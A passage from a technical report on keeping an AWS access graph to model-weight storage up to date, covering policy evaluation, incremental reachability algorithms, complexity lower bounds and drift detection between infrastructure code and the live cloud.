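The simplified rule has exceptions. If a bucket's policy grants access directly to a user in the same account, omitting that access from the user's permissions boundary doesn't block it. The role-assumption row may also be too strict within one account, where AWS generally lets a resource's policy grant access by itself. An evaluator that always requires both policies could then miss an edge, so role assumption within an account is worth testing with real requests.

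Checking each policy separately and combining the answers can also give the wrong result. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a role, Ace, in account 111 and a bucket in account 222. Ace's own policy allows it to read the bucket. AWS refuses the request if the bucket has no policy, but allows it if the bucket's policy admits account 111 without naming Ace. A check for Ace's name in the bucket's policy fails in both cases, so no way of combining that answer with the one from Ace's own policy can be right both times. The evaluator has to check the bucket's policy again for Ace's account.

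Barnett and colleagues, who work at AWS, compared their model with the real decision engine on about 1,500 policy combinations, and the results always matched. A program they wrote from AWS's public documentation missed two unusual cases, and AWS has since corrected the documentation. Other teams that build an evaluator from the documentation will probably miss a few cases too.

### Turning policies into formulas

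A program can decide whether one named role can read one named file mostly by matching text. Deciding whether anyone outside the company could ever read the file is harder, because there are too many possible requests to try them all. AWS built Zelkova for such questions. It turns a policy into a logical formula and gives it to a solver, a program that looks for values that make the formula true.

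Backes, Bolignano and colleagues described the method in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (2018). The formula for a policy is true when at least one allow statement matches the request and no deny statement does. One of their examples is a policy that lets everybody read a course's files, except that students can't read the exam answers. With *p* for the principal, *a* for the action and *r* for the file, it becomes

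(*a* = read ∧ *r* matches "cs240/\*") ∧ ¬(*a* = read ∧ *p* = students ∧ *r* = "cs240/Answer.pdf")

If the solver looks for an allowed request from somebody who is neither a student nor a teaching assistant, it finds one immediately, because the policy lets anyone in the world except students read the answers.

Wildcards such as the asterisk make the general problem PSPACE-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Zelkova runs several solvers in parallel and takes the first answer. If none finishes in time, it returns "unknown". In 2018 it answered 99% of questions within 160 milliseconds and handled between a few million and tens of millions a day. It later handled a billion solver queries a day.

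Zelkova's original model covered one policy at a time. Barnett and colleagues' newer tool combines policies of different types. Its median response time is 182 milliseconds, and 99% of answers arrive within 349 milliseconds. In 2025 it handled up to about a million requests a day inside AWS, but customers couldn't use it directly.

A graph builder probably doesn't need a solver for most edges. *Stop Guessing and Start Proving*, a 2022 conference talk, argued that Zelkova's formal guarantees are likely unnecessary for this kind of policy. AWSHound uses an ordinary evaluator and took about 15 minutes to process the organisation of more than 500 accounts. A solver that takes 182 milliseconds per question would need 22 days to answer one question for each of that graph's 10.5 million edges without parallel processing. A solver is more useful for a few complicated policies on the weights, especially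 those with several conditions or overlapping denials.

### How far one change reaches

Cartography's *Permissions Mapping* calls mapping every permission "infeasible both to calculate and store", so the tool draws edges only for permissions on a list. A graph of access to weights can also use a short list. In the example organisation, checking whether each of 12,000 principals can read each of 40 buckets takes 480,000 checks, and checking whether they can decrypt with each of the 40 keys takes another 480,000. If each role's trust policy admits five principals on average, role assumption adds at most 60,000 checks, for a total of about 1.02 million. Checking who can rewrite a policy would add more.

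The table estimates how many of these questions each change reopens, assuming 60 principals per account.

| Change | Questions to answer again |
|---|---|
| backup's trust policy admits ci-deploy | 1 |
| backup's trust policy admits its whole account | 60 |
| backup's own policy allows decryption with any key | 40 |
| A group of 50 users gets a new policy on buckets and keys | 4,000 |
| An account without weights moves to another part of the organisation | about 5,100 |
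| An organisation-wide service control policy changes its rule on reading buckets | up to 480,000 |
| An organisation-wide resource control policy changes its rules on buckets, keys and role assumption | up to 1,020,000 |

The last change is possible because, according to AWS, resource control policies cover all three services. At AWSHound's rate of about 11,700 edges a second, a million questions would take roughly a minute and a half, nearly a third of the five-minute target.

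The pipeline can usually avoid most of this work. Tightening a limit can only remove edges, so the evaluator needs to recheck only existing edges. Loosening a limit can only restore access that some policy already grants, so the evaluator needs to recheck only the cases where a limit blocks that access. If policies grant access in 5,000 of the million cases and limits block 1,000 of those, the evaluator has to recheck 4,000 cases after a tightening and 1,000 after a loosening, provided it has stored the blocked cases as well as the edges. If an edit tightens one rule and loosens another, it should recheck all 5,000.

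Some changes affect many edges without editing a policy. If an administrator turns off service control policies (SCPs) for the organisation, AWS detaches all of them. Turning them back on restores only the default policy, which allows everything, according to AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)*. The pipeline therefore has to treat this setting as an input to nearly every edge. SCPs never restrict the organisation's management account, so an evaluator that applied them there would miss real access.

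### The dependency index

A dependency index lists, for each policy or setting, the edges that the evaluator computed from it. AWSHound already stores part of this information, because each edge records which policies authorised it. Reversing those records gives a basic index. For the edge from backup to weights-key, the full list of inputs is longer:

- backup's own policies and its boundary
- the key's policy and grants
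- the service control policies above backup's account
- the resource control policies above the key's account

However, an index of existing edges misses edges that a policy change would create. Before Change 1, there is no edge from ci-deploy to backup, so a search for edges that depend on backup's trust policy would not find the one Change 1 would create. When a policy changes, the pipeline should therefore look up the edges computed from the old version, read the new version for principals, actions and resources it could match, and evaluate both sets. It can't rely only on the names in the new version, because a key policy that admits the whole account can cover roles it doesn't list, according to AWS's *Examining the key policy*.

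Groups, wildcards and tags (labels that people attach to resources and principals) make the index harder to maintain, because access can change while the policy's text stays the same.

| What changes | What the pipeline must recompute |
|---|---|
| A user joins or leaves a group | That user's edges |
| A group's policy | The edges of every member |
| Someone creates a bucket whose name matches a wildcard | Edges to that bucket from every principal with a matching policy |
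| AWS adds an action that matches a wildcard | Edges that depend on the new action |
| A tag on a role or resource | Edges whose policies test that tag |

AWSHound expands wildcards using a list of AWS actions built into each release, so a new action can be missing until the next update. Cloud Copilot, a collection of open-source tools, includes a list updated daily. For the few actions that expose weights, it is simpler to keep the wildcard as written and test whether it matches any of them. Access can also depend on tags. If backup may read any bucket tagged "nightly", anyone who can tag a bucket can give backup access to it. The event rules should therefore forward tag changes as well as policy edits.

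### Reusing answers for identical permission sets

Large organisations create many roles from the same template, so evaluating every role separately would repeat the same work hundreds of times. The evaluator can instead compute a fingerprint of everything that determines a principal's side of the decision and store one answer per fingerprint. If the 12,000 principals have 600 distinct permission sets, the principal's side of the 960,000 questions about buckets and keys takes only 48,000 evaluations.

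The fingerprint has to include the text of the role's policies, the permissions boundary, the group policies, the service control policies, and any tags or names that those policies refer to. For example, a policy that lets each user read a folder with their own name has the same text for everyone but gives each user access to a different folder. The resource's side needs a separate check for each principal, because a bucket's policy may name the backup role but not an otherwise identical one, or the two roles may be in different accounts.

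When an input changes, the evaluator computes a new fingerprint and looks for a stored answer. It can keep the old answer, which remains correct for any principal that still has the old permission set. Barnett and colleagues' tool similarly saves work by storing each policy's formula and reusing it in later questions.

### Exact answers and safe over-estimates

Even a perfect evaluator can't determine in advance whether every policy condition will be met. Suppose weights-key's policy denies decryption to requests from outside the company network. Whether that denial applies depends on where a future request comes from. When a condition can't be resolved, AWSHound keeps allows and ignores denials. This can produce false paths, but it avoids hiding a real one just because a condition is unknown.

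AWSHound handles keys less cautiously. It draws no decryption edge when it can't collect a key's policy, and it doesn't yet handle keys shared between accounts. If weights-key's policy named a role in another account, the graph would lack that role's decryption edge. A team using the tool for weights should mark both cases as undetermined.

AWS's policy simulator can wrongly report access as allowed or denied. According to AWS's *IAM policy testing with the IAM policy simulator*, the simulator doesn't evaluate resource control policies, so it may report access that such a policy blocks. It also relies on condition values entered by the user, and a wrong value can make it report a denial that a real caller wouldn't get.

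An evaluator that ignores every limit on access, including permissions boundaries, organisation-wide policies and denials, will report too many edges, but it will not miss a real one as long as it counts every grant. If it ignores a source of access, such as bucket policies or key grants, it can miss a path to the weights.

False edges still cause problems, and longer paths are more likely to contain one. If 10% of edges are false and the errors are independent, only 73% of three-edge paths are real. False edges do more harm when a program acts on them. AWS's feature for blocking public access treats a bucket as public if the solver times out, so a slower solver could lock out legitimate users even if nobody changed the policy.

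The team can combine the two approaches. A quick pass that ignores limits would reduce the example's million questions to the 5,000 in which some policy grants access, and exact evaluation would then remove most of the false edges. At 182 milliseconds per question, with ten questions running at a time, the exact pass would take about a minute and a half. Any edge that is still uncertain should stay in the graph, marked as conditional or undetermined.

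## Updating the set of paths to weight storage

After updating the edges, the pipeline must find which principals can now read the weights. It can search the whole graph again, which takes a few seconds in the example organisation, or it can adjust the previous result. Adjusting is faster on very large graphs but, if done carelessly, can keep showing access that no longer exists.

### Searching backward from the weights

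For each bucket, the search starts with the principals that can both read the bucket and decrypt its files, the set *R* ∩ *D*. It adds every principal that can assume one of them, then repeats this step for the newly added principals until it finds no new ones. It handles each principal and each edge at most once, so its running time is at worst proportional to the number of nodes plus the number of edges.

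For a graph the size of the example, a full rerun after every permission change is good enough. The example has 12,000 principals and at most 60,000 role-assumption edges, so one search takes at most 72,000 steps. Even a slow program, running a million steps a second, would finish one search in under a tenth of a second and separate searches from all 40 buckets in about three seconds. Repeating all 40 searches after each of 2,000 permission changes a day would use about 100 minutes of one processor's time.

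Larger graphs take longer to search. SpecterOps' graph of more than 500 accounts had about 160,000 nodes and 10.5 million edges. The same slow program would need 11 seconds for one search of that graph and seven minutes for 40, which is over the five-minute target. A compiled program could be many times faster, but only if it holds the edges in memory. If each step required a one-millisecond database request, even the small example would take 48 minutes. Memory is rarely a problem, since 10.5 million edges at eight bytes each take up 84 MB.

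The pipeline should store which principals can read the weights and one path for each, because there can be an enormous number of paths. A chain of 20 stages with a choice of two roles at each has only 40 roles but over a million paths. The search can record the edge through which it found each principal, which gives a shortest path with almost no extra computation. Closing that path may leave others open, so the team has to check the principal again after every fix.

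Adjusting the old answer becomes worthwhile when the graph is much larger than the example, or when the team wants to test thousands of hypothetical changes. It also helps if the team wants to know what every principal can reach, not only who can reach the weights.

### Adding an edge

Let *A* be the set of principals that can read the weights. When a new edge lets *u* assume *v*, the program checks two things:

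1. If *v* isn't in *A*, or *u* already is, *A* stays the same.
2. Otherwise, the program adds *u* to *A* and searches backward from *u*, skipping any principal already in *A*.

Similarly, if a new bucket or key permission puts a principal into *R* ∩ *D*, the program adds that principal to *A* and searches backward from there.

The example starts with only train-job in *A*. Change 1 lets ci-deploy assume backup, but backup isn't in *A*, so the program stores the edge and stops. Change 2 lets backup decrypt. Since backup can already read the bucket, it joins *A*, and the backward search then finds ci-deploy. The program has looked at two of the 12,000 principals.

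Additions also take little computation in the long run. As long as nothing is removed, a principal can join *A* only once, so any series of additions takes at most as much work as one full search, plus a quick check for each new edge. A single addition can still take a lot of work if it gives thousands of principals access at once.

### Removing an edge

Removals are harder because a principal may have another route. One approach is to count the roles in *A* that each principal can assume, adding one if the principal has direct access to the weights. When an edge disappears, the program lowers the principal's count. If the count reaches zero, the program removes the principal from *A* and lowers the count of every principal that could assume it.

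After both changes, backup's only support is its direct access, and ci-deploy's only support is its edge to backup. If an engineer revokes backup's permission to decrypt, backup's support count falls to zero, then ci-deploy's does, and both correctly leave *A*. If ci-deploy could also assume train-job, its count would fall only from two to one, and it would correctly stay in *A*.

Counting fails when roles can assume each other in a loop. Suppose backup can also assume ci-deploy, perhaps to start a rebuild after restoring files. Backup then has two supports, and losing its permission to decrypt leaves one, the edge to ci-deploy. The only support for ci-deploy is its edge to backup. Neither count reaches zero, so both roles stay in *A* and the team's alert stays open, even though neither role can read the weights anymore.

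Gupta, Mumick and Subrahmanian published a remedy in 1993, now known as delete-and-rederive. The program first removes from *A* every principal that has any path using the lost permission, even if it also has another path. It then restores each removed principal that has direct access or an edge to a principal still in *A*. Each restored principal may justify restoring others, so the program repeats this step until nothing changes.

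The table shows the result when an engineer removes backup's permission to decrypt and the two roles can assume each other.

| | *A* if there is no other route | *A* if ci-deploy can also assume train-job |
|---|---|---|
| Before the removal | train-job, backup, ci-deploy | train-job, backup, ci-deploy |
| After deleting | train-job | train-job |
| After rederiving | train-job | train-job, ci-deploy, backup |

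In the right-hand column, ci-deploy reappears because it can assume train-job, and backup reappears because it can assume ci-deploy. The engineer removed backup's own right to decrypt, but backup can still read the weights in two steps.

Delete-and-rederive can do much unnecessary work. If 3,000 staff can reach the weights through either of two roles, removing one role's access makes the program delete all 3,000 from *A* and then restore them. Storing one path per principal reduces this work, because the program deletes only the principals whose stored path used the removed edge. The stored paths contain no loops, so two roles can't stay in *A* only because each can reach the other.

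The program should publish the new set only after it finishes rederiving. Anyone who read the set between the two stages would see too few principals with access, which is a more dangerous error than seeing too many. Many teams could avoid the problem by using the short algorithm for additions and rerunning the full search after removals. New paths would appear immediately, but a removed path would stay in the graph for a few seconds too long.

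If the graph contains conditional or undetermined edges, the program keeps one version of *A* without them and a larger version with them. For example, when a collector finally reads a key's policy and finds no permission there, the program treats this as a removal from the larger version.

### Steps that need two permissions

So far the search has handled the need for both bucket access and decryption by starting from *R* ∩ *D*. A more general way is to write the conditions as rules in Datalog, a language in which a fact holds if every condition in some rule for it holds. Two rules cover a bucket whose files the storage service decrypts:

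```
can_read(P, B) :- reads_bucket(P, B), key_of(B, K), decrypts(P, K).
can_read(P, B) :- can_assume(P, Q), can_read(Q, B).
```

Under the first rule, a principal P can read the weights in bucket B if P can read B and decrypt with B's key. Under the second, P can read the weights if P can assume a principal Q that can read them.

If the team encrypted the files before uploading them, the rules have to follow the two permissions separately and combine them at the end:

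```
gets_files(P, B) :- reads_bucket(P, B).
gets_files(P, B) :- can_assume(P, Q), gets_files(Q, B).
gets_key(P, K) :- decrypts(P, K).
gets_key(P, K) :- can_assume(P, Q), gets_key(Q, K).
can_read(P, B) :- gets_files(P, B), key_of(B, K), gets_key(P, K).
```

When a new fact arrives, a Datalog program checks only the rules that the fact helps satisfy. Change 2 adds the fact that backup can decrypt with weights-key. The program finds the stored fact that backup can read the bucket, derives that backup can read the weights, and then uses the second rule to derive that ci-deploy can read them too. If the decryption permission had arrived first, the program would have stored it and derived nothing until the bucket permission arrived.

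A directed hypergraph expresses the same logic in graph form. An ordinary edge has one starting node, but a hyperedge can have several and applies only when all of them hold. The program counts the unmet conditions on each hyperedge. For backup and weights-prod, the count starts at two, falls to one when the bucket permission is present, and reaches zero when the decryption permission is too. The total time for all additions is again proportional to the size of the hypergraph. Removals can leave the same loops as before, so they need delete-and-rederive or an equivalent method.

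### Incremental views and differential dataflow

Database designers faced this problem before security teams did. A view is the stored result of a query, and incremental view maintenance updates the result from the changes to the data. For the set *R* ∩ *D*, if Δ*R* and Δ*D* are the newly added members, the new results are

(*R* ∩ Δ*D*) ∪ (Δ*R* ∩ *D*) ∪ (Δ*R* ∩ Δ*D*)

Change 2 adds only backup to *D*, so the program checks only whether backup is in *R*. Removals are easy to handle for a query like this one, which doesn't refer to its own result. The rule for role assumption does, which allows loops.

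Differential dataflow, which McSherry, Murray, Isaacs and Isard introduced in 2013, handles loops by recording the round in which each result appeared. The first round contains principals with direct access, the second adds those that need one role assumption, and so on. A result in one round can depend only on results from the round before. The table applies this to the loop between backup and ci-deploy, leaving out the extra route through train-job.

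| Round | Before backup loses decryption | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | train-job, backup | train-job |
| 2 | train-job, backup, ci-deploy | train-job |
| 3 | train-job, backup, ci-deploy | train-job |

Once backup drops out of round 1, ci-deploy no longer belongs in round 2, so backup no longer belongs in round 3. The program stores only the differences between rounds and between versions of the data, and it revisits only those that a change affects.

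This method uses extra memory, and sometimes does extra work when the answer stays the same. If a new edge lets 3,000 principals reach the weights one step sooner, the program must update the rounds for all of them, even though they all had access already. Materialize, a commercial database, is built on this method, so a team could write the rules as queries without programming the updates. Using it is probably excessive for 72,000 steps, but reasonable for a company that already runs such a database.

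### Google's index for nested groups

Google has a similar problem on a much larger scale. Its permission system, Zanzibar, checks whether a user is allowed to do something, such as opening a document, and permissions often go to groups that contain other groups. Following the nesting one level at a time would be too slow, so Google built an index called Leopard, which its engineers described in a 2019 paper.

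Leopard stores the set of groups that directly include each user and, for each group, the set of all groups nested anywhere inside it. To check whether a user belongs to a group, it tests whether the user's set and the group's set overlap. In the example, the same method would store the roles that ci-deploy can assume directly, {backup}, and all the roles that lead to the weights, {train-job, backup, ci-deploy}. Both sets contain backup, so ci-deploy has access.

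The paper gives the following figures for a week of operation:

| | Median | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Queries per second | 1.56 million | 2.22 million |
| Response time | under 150 microseconds | under 1 millisecond |
| Index updates per second | about 500 | about 1,500 |

The index that makes queries fast also makes updates take more work. Adding one group to another can change tens of thousands of index entries, because everything inside the first group is now inside the second. Google rebuilds the index periodically from a snapshot and applies recent changes on top, much like combining a nightly scan with change events.

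A team guarding 40 buckets can store one yes or no for each principal and bucket, which takes 480,000 bits, or 60 KB, so it doesn't need an index of every pair. Leopard also covers only nested membership, so a step that needs two permissions at once would require a separate check.

### What theory allows

Computer scientists call this problem dynamic reachability, which means determining whether one node can reach another as edges are added and removed. Karczmarz and Włodarczyk (2026) summarise the known methods in *Breaking Two Barriers for Dynamic Planar Reachability*. For a graph with *n* nodes, keeping a complete table of which nodes can reach which others takes about *n*² steps per update. Algebraic methods take about *n*^1.41 steps per update or query. None of these methods beats an ordinary search when the graph is sparse and queries are as frequent as updates.

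For 12,000 principals, *n*² is 144 million and *n*^1.41 is about 560,000, while the backward search takes 72,000 steps. These figures leave out constant factors, which tend to be large for algebraic methods. The exponent 1.41 should now fall, because it depends on how fast computers can multiply matrices. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) explains OpenAI's recent proof that the exponent for matrix multiplication is at most 2.25, down from about 2.37. But the exponent for reachability would have to fall below about 1.19 for the algebraic method to take fewer steps than the backward search in this example.

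Faster methods exist for planar graphs, which can be drawn without crossing edges. Karczmarz and Włodarczyk reduce the time per operation to about *n*^0.664, or *n*^0.49 if all changes are known in advance. Identity graphs are rarely planar, since three users who can each assume the same three roles force a crossing. However, one idea from the method for changes known in advance is more widely useful. If the team knows which nodes the next batch of changes will touch, it can replace the rest of the graph with a small summary of how those nodes reach each other, then test each change on the summary.

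#### Which limits still stand

Most proofs that dynamic reachability is hard are conditional. They show that a faster method would also solve some other problem faster than researchers believed possible. In October 2026, several of those beliefs turned out to be false.

In 2014, Abboud and Vassilevska Williams argued that counting the nodes reachable from a fixed source takes nearly as long after each change as a full search. With the arrows reversed, this count is the number of principals that can reach the weights. Their argument relied on the strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH), which held that no algorithm for a general class of logic puzzles with *n* variables is substantially faster than trying all 2^*n* assignments. *Unconditional Boolean Dynamic Lower Bounds from Disjointness* (Ko, 2026) explains that an algorithm whose running time grew more slowly than exponentially for 3-SAT,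 a simple class of these puzzles, would refute the weaker exponential time hypothesis and therefore SETH. OpenAI and Anthropic released such algorithms in October, and *Lower Bounds for Structured OMv, APSP, and Triangle Detection* (Abboud, Akmal and colleagues, 2026) counts them among recent breakthroughs. Because SETH has been refuted, the 2014 argument no longer supports a limit on how quickly the count can be updated.

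In the same month, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, used an algorithm that Anthropic's Claude discovered to refute two other common assumptions, about how fast an algorithm can find three numbers that sum to zero and how fast it can find shortest paths between all pairs of nodes. Removing a limit doesn't provide a faster method, however, and they point out that their work gives no new algorithm for problems known only to be at least as hard as these two, including several dynamic ones.

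The online matrix-vector (OMv) conjecture is a separate assumption. A program receives an *n* × *n* table *M* of zeros and ones and may prepare for as long as it likes, within reason. It then receives *n* columns one at a time, and for each column *v* it must compute

*w*[*i*] = OR over *j* of (*M*[*i*, *j*] AND *v*[*j*])

before seeing the next. According to the conjecture, this takes about *n*³ steps in total, so preparation doesn't help much.

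This calculation is close to what the pipeline computes. Let *M*[*i*, *j*] be 1 if principal *i* can assume role *j*, and let *v*[*j*] be 1 if role *j* can currently read the weights directly. Then *w*[*i*] is 1 exactly when principal *i* can read the weights by assuming one role. Each new column *v* requires up to *n* permission changes and *n* questions. If *n* columns take *n*³ steps, an average change or question takes about *n* steps, which is roughly the square root of the number of possible edges. With 60,000 edges, that is about 245 steps, compared with 72,000 for a full search, so the conjecture doesn't rule out a much faster method.

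The OMv conjecture was still open in November 2026, and Abboud and colleagues continue to build on it. They also study tables with limited variety, measured by a number *d* called the VC dimension. If the conjecture holds, limited variety can speed up the calculation by a factor of about *n*^(1/*d*), but not much more. Nobody seems to have measured *d* for a real identity graph. A simpler way to use the graph's structure is to merge principals that can assume exactly the same roles and are otherwise interchangeable.

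Several other results rest on OMv:

- *From Incremental Transitive Cover to Strongly Polynomial Maximum Flow* (2025) derives a limit for a problem closely related to tracking reachability between all pairs of nodes while edges are only added. With *m* edges, the total time can't be much below *m*^1.5, or about 15 million steps for 60,000 edges. Tracking access to a single target takes no more than one full search in total.
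- *Hardness of Dynamic Core and Truss Decompositions* (2025) derives limits for changing networks of AND and OR conditions, the same logic as a path whose steps need two permissions.
- *The Role of Semirings in Incremental View Maintenance* (2026) uses OMv to show that some database views can't have fast updates.

Researchers had used stronger versions of OMv to argue that the *n*^1.41 method is nearly the best possible. In these "hinted" versions, the program gets partial information about the next column in advance. Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted them for columns shorter than about *n*^0.12, and *Thin matrix products up to D <= N^0.172* (2026) widened the range. The main limits use columns of length around *n*^0.53 and still stand. The limits that no longer stand concern methods with the fastest queries, so better versions of those methods may be possible.

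Ko proves, without relying on unproven assumptions, that some update or query must access memory on the order of (log *n* / log log *n*)² times, even if edges are only added and every query has the same target. For 12,000 principals this is about 13, ignoring constants, so it is no obstacle in practice. Additions can still take little total time, because the limit applies to the slowest single update, not the average.

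| Assumption | Limit it supported | Status |
|---|---|---|
| SETH | Counting what can reach one target takes nearly a full search per change | Refuted, October 2026 |
| k-Cycle hypothesis | On sparse graphs, with limited preparation, updates and queries can't both be much faster than a full search | Karczmarz and Włodarczyk still relied on it in October 2026 |
| OMv conjecture | Updates and queries can't both be much faster than the square root of the number of edges | Open, November 2026 |
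| None | About (log *n* / log log *n*)² memory accesses | Proved, October 2026 |

These limits apply to the worst possible sequence of changes. Most real permission changes affect few principals, and even the simple algorithms process such changes almost immediately.

### How BloodHound changed its updates in 2026

After loading new data, BloodHound derives more edges from combinations of collected facts, a stage called post-processing. Each run used to delete and recreate every derived edge of a given type. Version 9.1.0 changed this in May 2026 for several edge types, and now writes to the database only when an edge of those types appears or disappears (SpecterOps, 2026).

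That saves database work, but unlike the incremental algorithms above, BloodHound may still recompute all the edges, compare them with the stored ones and write only the differences. The release notes describe how it writes edges but not how it computes them. They describe the new method as faster but give no figures.

The April version from SpecterOps (2026) stopped creating placeholder objects when it had data from only one side of a link between Azure and Active Directory, which reportedly made analysis much faster for large Azure customers. In October, SpecterOps shortened post-processing again and used database indexes to remove old edges faster. It gave no figures for those changes either, so a team that wants to know the benefit has to time processing on its own data before and after an upgrade.

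If a program writes only differences, an error in its record of what the database contains can persist, whereas recreating every edge in each run usually restores any that were wrongly missing. Simultaneous updates are another risk. Version 9.1.0 also fixed a fault in which loading data and saving a log of changes could block each other and interrupt processing. A team that maintains its paths incrementally should therefore run the full search every night and compare the result with the maintained paths. If both used the same edges, any mismatch is a bug in the update program.

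### A hypergraph paper's claimed speed-ups

*Scalable Privilege Analysis for Multi-Cloud Big Data Platforms* (Sitharaman, Karim and colleagues, 2025) claims that hypergraphs make privilege analysis much faster. The paper combines hypergraphs with Next Generation Access Control (NGAC), an access-control standard developed at the US institute NIST. It compares this method with ordinary NGAC and with attribute-based access control (ABAC), which grants access according to labels on users and resources.

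The claimed speed-ups of 10 times over ABAC and four times over ordinary NGAC are based on timings from a Python simulation with artificial policies. With 4,000 users, finding excessive privileges took 1.2 seconds with ABAC, 0.45 with ordinary NGAC and 0.12 with the hypergraph. Sitharaman and colleagues wrote all three versions themselves, so the speed-ups depend partly on how well they wrote the two slower ones.

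The paper's largest figure, a 100,000-fold speed-up over ABAC at 1,000 users, comes from dividing *n*³ (a billion operations) by *n* log *n* (about 10,000), not from a measurement. It is inconsistent with the paper's own timings. Sitharaman and colleagues fitted curves in which ABAC's time grows as *n*^2.94 and the hypergraph's as *n*^1.12. Extrapolating back from the times at 4,000 users gives about 20 milliseconds for ABAC at 1,000 users and about 25 for the hypergraph, which would make the hypergraph slightly slower.

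The reported graph sizes also look calculated rather than measured. For 4,000 users, they are 16 million edges for ABAC, 4,000 for ordinary NGAC and 252,000 hyperedges, which almost exactly match *n*², *n* and *n*^1.5. But the simulation gives each user between one and five roles, so the links between users and roles alone should number around 12,000, more than the 4,000 reported for NGAC. In a separate case with only 250 users, the hypergraph took 0.3 seconds, longer than with 4,000 users, which is hard to reconcile with a time that grows with the number of users.

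The theory is incomplete as well. The paper promises rigorous proofs but contains only sketches and defers the full versions. One sketch connects √*n* groups of users to √*n* groups of resources and concludes that there are *n*^1.5 hyperedges, but √*n* times √*n* is *n*. The formula for a user's permissions on a resource includes only the permissions shared by all the relevant hyperedges. If one hyperedge let backup read a file and another let it delete the file, the formula would give backup neither permission, whereas AWS adds together the permissions from separate policies.

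Hypergraphs are still a good way to represent steps that need two permissions, but Sitharaman and colleagues don't show that they help keep a graph current. Building the hypergraph takes about *n*² operations, and the paper leaves updating it after a policy change to future work. For the example's 12,000 principals, each rebuild would take about 144 million operations, 2,000 times as many as one backward search.

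## Detecting drift from the declared infrastructure

An up-to-date graph shows who can read the weights, but not whether that access was intended. To check, the team compares the cloud with its infrastructure code and with a list of paths it has approved. It needs the list because a new path can open even when every setting declared in the code still matches the cloud.

### Three states and the tools that compare them

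A cloud managed through code has three states, as Yang, Guan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents*:

- The declared state is what the code says should exist.
- The recorded state is what the deployment tool last noted about the resources it manages. Terraform, the most widely used tool of this kind, keeps it in a state file.
- The actual state is what exists in the cloud.

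CloudFormation, AWS's own tool, deploys resources in groups called stacks, each declared in a template. Its equivalent of a plan is a change set. Together, the two tools offer five comparisons.

| Operation | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Terraform refresh-only run | Recorded state and actual state |
| Terraform plan | Declared state and actual state |
| CloudFormation drift detection | Last deployed template and actual state |
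| Standard change set | New template and last deployed template |
| Drift-aware change set | New template, last deployed template and actual state |

AWS (2025) added the drift-aware kind in November 2025, because standard change sets ignore direct edits.

The team should base its drift alerts on plans rather than refresh-only runs. Suppose an engineer makes Change 2 by editing backup's policy directly. A refresh-only run reports the difference and, if someone approves it, writes the new policy into the state file without touching the cloud, as HashiCorp's *Run a refresh-only operation* describes. The next refresh-only run finds nothing, but a plan would still show the difference because the code doesn't allow backup to decrypt.

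Neither tool looks for resources that nobody declared. Terraform refreshes only the resources it manages, according to HashiCorp's *Detecting and Managing Drift with Terraform*, and CloudFormation checks only those in the stack. If the engineer makes Change 2 with a key grant, both policies still match the code and neither tool reports anything. Both tools also miss a bucket that someone creates by hand for a copy of the weights. Undeclared resources are common. In Firefly's *The State of IaC 2025* (2025), a vendor survey, 89% of respondents had adopted infrastructure as code but only 6% had complete coverage.

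CloudFormation also skips parts of what it does manage. AWS's *Detect unmanaged configuration changes to stacks and resources with drift detection* lists several gaps:

- It checks only properties that the template or its parameters set explicitly.
- It never checks the KMSKeyId property, which identifies a resource's encryption key.
- It doesn't check stacks nested inside the one it is checking.
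- It can give wrong results when a role and a policy attached to it are in different stacks.

CloudFormation gives a stack the status IN_SYNC even when it can't check any of its resources. The team should therefore count the resources that CloudFormation checked and treat the rest as unknown.

### How common drift is and what causes it

In Firefly's *The agentic era widened IaC's maturity gap* (2026), 48% of teams said they changed production outside their code several times a week, and one in five had no process for detecting or fixing drift. Firefly sells drift detection and gives its sample size only as "hundreds". Its two summaries of the survey also differ. The first says 35% of respondents tied drift to multiple costly incidents, while *The State of IaC 2026* (2026) says a third tied it to a single costly incident. Datadog (2024) also found manual changes to be common, with at least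 38% of organisations on AWS having deployed software or taken sensitive actions by hand in production within 14 days.

Yang and colleagues interviewed staff at a major cloud provider about why engineers bypass the code. The staff described urgent repairs, live debugging, and performance tuning, where writing code for every trial is too slow. The drift remains when nobody copies the change back into the code. Deployment can also cause drift. Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues (2026) note in *RIVA* that bugs in deployment tools can leave permissions applied to only some of the intended services.

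AI-written code may be adding to the problem. In Spacelift's *2026 Infrastructure Automation Report* (2026), another vendor survey, 78% of more than 400 decision makers said their organisations used AI to generate infrastructure code without review. The report lists drift as one of the results. None of these surveys measured how often drift gave someone new access to data.

### Changed settings and changed access

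Most changed settings don't open an attack path. A program that adds machines when demand rises causes drift all day, and reporting every change would make the few that matter hard to find. Bhagvanthakur (2026), in *Demo*, presents tfdrift, a tool that ranks drift by the type of resource and setting. It treats changes to access policies and key policies as critical and changes to tags as low priority.

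Bhagvanthakur made 62 changes in a test environment, eight of them relevant to security. Reporting only the top two of four levels cut the alerts from 62 to 17 and kept seven of the eight security changes (87.5%, although the paper gives 94%). Eight cases are too few for a reliable rate. Scans of 80% of the Terraform workspaces also failed at first because variable files were missing, and 15% still failed after a fix.

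Ranking edits by type doesn't show whether an edit opens a path. Removing a permission from backup's policy and adding the right to decrypt both rank as critical, though the first reduces access and the second expands it. A new tag ranks lowest, yet it can open a path if a policy grants access to every bucket with that tag. One small edit can also open many paths. Once backup can read the weights, changing its trust policy to allow the whole account instead of just ci-deploy could give dozens of principals access to them.

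Access can also change while the settings still match the code. If AWS adds a permission to one of its managed policies, the code still names the right policy. If engineers make Changes 1 and 2 through normal deployments, the actual state matches the declared state, but ci-deploy can read the weights. To detect these cases, the team has to compare access directly.

### Comparing two graphs

The simplest comparison is between lists of readers. Let *A*₁ be the set of principals that could read a bucket's weights before a change and *A*₂ the set afterwards. The new readers are the members of *A*₂ that aren't in *A*₁.

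This misses a new route for an existing reader. Listing every path would catch it, but even a small graph can contain millions of paths. The program can instead compare live steps. A step is live if it is a principal's direct access to the weights, or a role-assumption edge that leads to a principal in *A*. With *L*₁ and *L*₂ as the sets of live steps before and after,

new steps = *L*₂ \ *L*₁  and  lost steps = *L*₁ \ *L*₂

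where the backslash means "without the members of". Every new path contains at least one new step, because a path made only of steps that were already live existed before. The table applies four edits in order, starting when only train-job can read the weights.

| Edit | Readers | Live steps |
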